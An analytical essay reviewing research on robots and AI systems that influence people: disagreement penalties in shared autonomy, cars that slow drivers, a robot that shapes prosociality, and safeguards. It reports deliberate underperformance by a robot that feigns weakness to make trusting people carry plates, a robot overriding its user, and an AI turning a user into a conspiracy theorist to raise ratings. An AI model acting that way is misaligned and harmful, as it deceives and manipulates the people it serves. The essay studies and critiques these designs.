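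If a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, only the arm's movements affect the task, so a robot that maximised task performance alone would ignore the person. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, therefore add a penalty for disagreement. Suppose picking up the right-hand bottle is worth 10 and the left-hand one 6, and a stubborn user who wants the left one would disagree for five steps. With a penalty of 1 per step, going right is worth 5, so the robot goes left. With a penalty of 0.5, going right is worth 7.5, so the robot overrides the user. In a test with 51 people, this design improved team performance over a robot that always followed the user, and trust stayed high. But the designer sets the penalty, and therefore how much the user's wishes count.

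### Drivers who stop yielding

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested how long a car can keep influencing the same driver. Their simulated car used leader–follower planning and earned reward for slowing the driver down. Forty-five people online and 10 in a driving simulator each interacted with it 36 times. By the end, the online participants yielded less often and the simulator drivers got further along the road (p < 0.001 for both). The scoring never changed, and the simulator drivers had practised until they reached expert scores, so the most likely explanation is that people had learned what the car would do.

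The researchers then built a car that predicts how a driver's responses will change. Twenty people drove alongside it 60 times, and it remained better at slowing them down or crossing in front of them than cars with a fixed model of human behavior. The drivers also found it harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more. In a related experiment, a drone earned rewards for keeping people unsure of its goal, and it switched at random between giving way early and giving way late.

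Sagheb and colleagues define influence as a change in a person's behaviour that raises the robot's reward. The definition does not require the person to benefit, and a driver may well gain nothing when a self-driving car slows them down to raise its own reward.

### A robot that tries to make people more helpful

In *Strategic Shaping of Human Prosociality*, Zahedi, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a robot plan how to raise a person's willingness to help. They used an online game in which a person and a robot each collect their own tokens from rooms on a grid. In every round, one of them is trapped in a room until the other comes to free them, which takes up the rescuer's time. The 540 players knew their partner was a robot. Their pay was fixed, and nobody told them to help.

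Some players had a robot that rescued them, and others had one that never did. In each group, the robot also made its room flash for some players when it needed help. Having a robot that helped multiplied a player's odds of helping the robot by 10.42 (95% confidence interval 5.09 to 21.32). Flashing had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance (odds ratio 1.74, p = 0.077).

The paper describes the first result as players being 10.42 times more likely to help, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 30% of players would help an unhelpful robot, multiplying the odds by 10.42 raises this to 82%, which is still a large effect. Differences between the groups may account for a little of it, because the two groups with a helpful robot came from an earlier study and the researchers added the other two later.

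The robot's human model treats prosociality as a hidden state with four levels, from non-prosocial to highly prosocial. It includes the probability that a player at each level helps, and the probability that the player changes level after the robot helps, signals or does neither. The robot sees a player's choice only when the robot itself is trapped, so the researchers estimated these probabilities by expectation-maximization, which PREC also uses to group users. They tried two to five levels, kept four because that version fitted best, and named the levels afterwards.

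Helping and signalling each reduce the robot's reward by 15 units. Each time somebody needs rescuing, the robot also earns a reward that depends on the player's level. In the main test, this reward was 0, 2.9, 13.9 or 40.8 units, from the bottom level to the top. Moving a player from the bottom level to the top therefore adds more reward than a rescue takes away. The designer decides how steeply the reward rises between levels. In simulations with only two rescue opportunities, the robot usually helped only when the reward rose more steeply than in the main test.

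The researchers then ran nine-round games with 100 new players, 20 for each of five robot strategies. The table compares the other four strategies with the learned one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Robot's strategy | Team tokens per round | Rate at which people helped |
|---|---|---|
| Always help and signal | +0.03 | −8 points |
| Never help or signal | −12.96* | −17 points* |
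| Tit-for-tat | −5.19* | −4 points |
| Short-sighted (plans one step ahead) | −6.13* | −18 points* |

### Why the tie with always helping matters

A robot that always helps doesn't need to estimate anyone's prosociality or plan how to change it, and it is easy to explain to the people who meet it. In the study, its team collected as many tokens as the team whose robot used the learned strategy. Zahedi and colleagues reply that the learned strategy required fewer sacrifices from the robot, which the token count doesn't measure. That could matter for a robot with urgent work of its own. They also point out that people helped more often under the learned strategy, but a gap of 8 points between groups of 20 could easily be chance. With groups this small, the study also can't rule out a modest advantage for either strategy.

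The learned strategy's lead over tit-for-tat is also weaker evidence of shaping than it seems. The team collected more tokens, but people didn't help significantly more often. A trapped player can start collecting again as soon as they are freed, so a robot that helps more can raise the team's total without changing anyone's attitude.

The model also can't show why people helped. A player may have felt grateful to the robot for rescuing them, or may have learned from that rescue that rescues were possible. Pure self-interest could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a player gives up 5 tokens to free the robot and would gain 12 from being freed later. A player who cares only about their own tokens should still help if they think it raises their chance of rescue by more than about 42 percentage points.

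Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that they based their conclusions on inferred patterns of behaviour, because they could not observe people's true intentions. They report that the robot's belief moved towards the higher levels faster under the learned strategy. But the robot does not observe a player make a choice when it rescues them, so any change in its belief at that point comes from the model's assumptions about what a rescue does.

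A better test would be whether players still helped in a final round, when they knew the robot could no longer repay them. Another would be to pair players with a new human partner. The paper describes the hidden state as a willingness to help other people as well as the robot, but players only had the chance to help the robot.

### Misleading people who trust the robot

The token game shows a robot gaining by being helpful, but a robot can also gain by appearing less able than it is. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, give the example of a person and a robot setting a table. On each of two turns, only one of them can carry plates, up to two at a time. Both want more plates on the table but would rather the other carried them, so each one's reward is the number of plates on the table minus a penalty for their own effort. For each turn, the penalty is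 the square of the number of plates they carried, multiplied by 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

| Situation | Robot brings | Person brings | Plates | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's effort penalty | 2, then 2 | none | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot misleads a trusting person | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |

When the robot brings a single plate, the trusting person infers that carrying is hard for it and takes over. The robot gains 0.4, the person loses 2, and one fewer plate reaches the table. The robot arrives at this plan by maximising its own reward under the assumption that people take its actions at face value, even though nobody programmed it to deceive.

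Suspicion protects people only some of the time. If a person has good reason to think carrying is easy for robots and knows it might be a trick, one missing plate won't convince them otherwise, and the robot has to bring all four. If they have no idea how hard carrying is for the robot, the trick works even if they are perfectly rational.

A robot that misleads a person can also leave both better off. In one simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal, and the robot began by pulling it the wrong way. The person concluded that the robot put little value on reaching the goal and took over sooner. Both had lower total penalties than when the robot pushed towards the goal throughout.

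Ten volunteers then balanced a simulated pole on a moving cart with a robot's help. One version of the robot always helped. The other deliberately unbalanced the pole at the start, using a simple rule based on the theory. People spent more time steering with the second version (p < 0.001), but the pole stayed upright for less of the time (p < 0.05). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted the pole upright fell from 5.60 with the first version to 3.45 with the second, although that was one of its goals. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well, so they didn't notice that they had been misled.

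Losey and Sadigh see a use for this in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can stop patients from exerting themselves. The method made people in the study work harder, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's balancing improved.

### Whether a robot should try to change people

People influence each other all the time, and a robot will always affect what people in the same room do. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) argues that an act can't be judged ethical or unethical just because it changes someone's behaviour. In MacCoun and Polcz's prisoner's dilemma, a robot that brings about mutual cooperation raises each side's payoff from 4 to 8, which even a selfish person should welcome.

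The objection is that a robot rewarded for getting a person to behave a certain way has an incentive to use any method that works. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) calls manipulation intentional when designers make engagement or compliance one of the robot's objectives. Manipulation can also be unintentional, when a robot that puts too much weight on a user's comfort or agreement gradually narrows what it shows them. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes influence as a particular threat to autonomy when people are unaware of it, and mentions children and the elderly.

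The token-game robot was designed to increase helping, and it does so mainly by helping, which is not sinister. But it earns 40.8 when the player is at the top level, whether or not that is good for the player.

A robot rewarded for satisfying people can still gain by making them easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that can turn a person called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first dose of conspiracy content at −100, but once converted he rates each further dose at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, it does best by converting him whenever it has at least three steps. Judging outcomes only by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but the system would then keep following those preferences even if he later changed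 his mind for good reasons.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Under one of them, a plan is acceptable only if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The table applies this test to the prisoner's dilemma, assuming that both sides would defect without the robot's influence.

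| Outcome | Value to a self-interested person | Value to the same person once prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 4 | 8 |
| Both cooperate | 8 | 16 |
| Person cooperates, robot defects | 0 | 12 |

Mutual cooperation passes because the person prefers it to mutual defection both before and after they change. The last outcome fails because the person would object to it while still self-interested, even though they would approve of it after becoming prosocial. A robot could therefore exploit someone and still receive their sincere approval, so asking people afterwards whether they are happy isn't enough.

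Under this test, a robot that could help someone give up a habit they enjoy might have to do nothing, because the person would object while they still had the habit. The test also requires the robot to know every set of preferences the person might come to have, but robots struggle to identify even the current set.

### Whether the proposed safeguards are enough

Zahedi and colleagues propose five safeguards: transparency about the robot's adaptation, consent with a chance to opt out, no more influence than necessary, bounded action costs, and audit logs. They list these briefly at the end of the paper but did not test them.

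Consent works best when the influence still works after the robot has announced it. A stroke patient can agree to a robot making an exercise harder, and the exercise will be just as demanding. A robot that always helps can also say so without losing its influence. Other robots would lose much of their intended influence if they were transparent. The trick with the plates fails if the robot tells people that it could carry two, and the influence of Sagheb's drone depends on people not knowing when it will give way.

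Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that people respond socially to robots even when they know they are dealing with a machine. They cite an experiment in which participants knew they could stop a tedious task at any time, yet almost half carried on when a robot urged them to. A person could therefore give informed consent to a robot's influence and still be unable to resist it. Bystanders usually have no chance to consent.

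Berzuk and colleagues suggest putting more of the duty on manufacturers. They compare manufacturers to businesses that serve alcohol, which must by law protect customers because they profit from encouraging a risk. This would cover bystanders too, although someone would still have to decide which kinds of influence count as harm.

A rule of minimum necessary influence must specify what the influence is necessary for. Always helping may be enough if the goal is to get trapped players out quickly, but a great deal of influence could count as necessary if the goal is to make people as prosocial as possible.

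Limiting action costs could even favour deception. In Zahedi's model, these costs measure the robot's effort, and misleading people can take less effort than honest work. Bringing four plates takes 1.6 units of effort, while bringing one and letting the person take over takes 0.2. A limit on what the person may lose would protect them better.

Audit logs could reveal patterns that no single user would notice, such as a robot that often asks for help with things it can do alone. But to show whether people ended up worse off, the logs would need to record how people fared as well as what the robot did and believed. Many people would also not want a company to keep a file that rates their prosociality.

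These safeguards restrict how the robot may influence people, but they still reward it for changing them. A designer could remove that reward and have the robot maximise the tokens that both sides collect, provided the person ends up with no fewer than they would have had without the robot. The robot would still have reason to rescue people, and to encourage them to rescue it when both would gain. The condition is easy to check in a game that counts tokens, but in a kitchen or on a road the robot would have to estimate how well the person is doing, using a human model that may be wrong.
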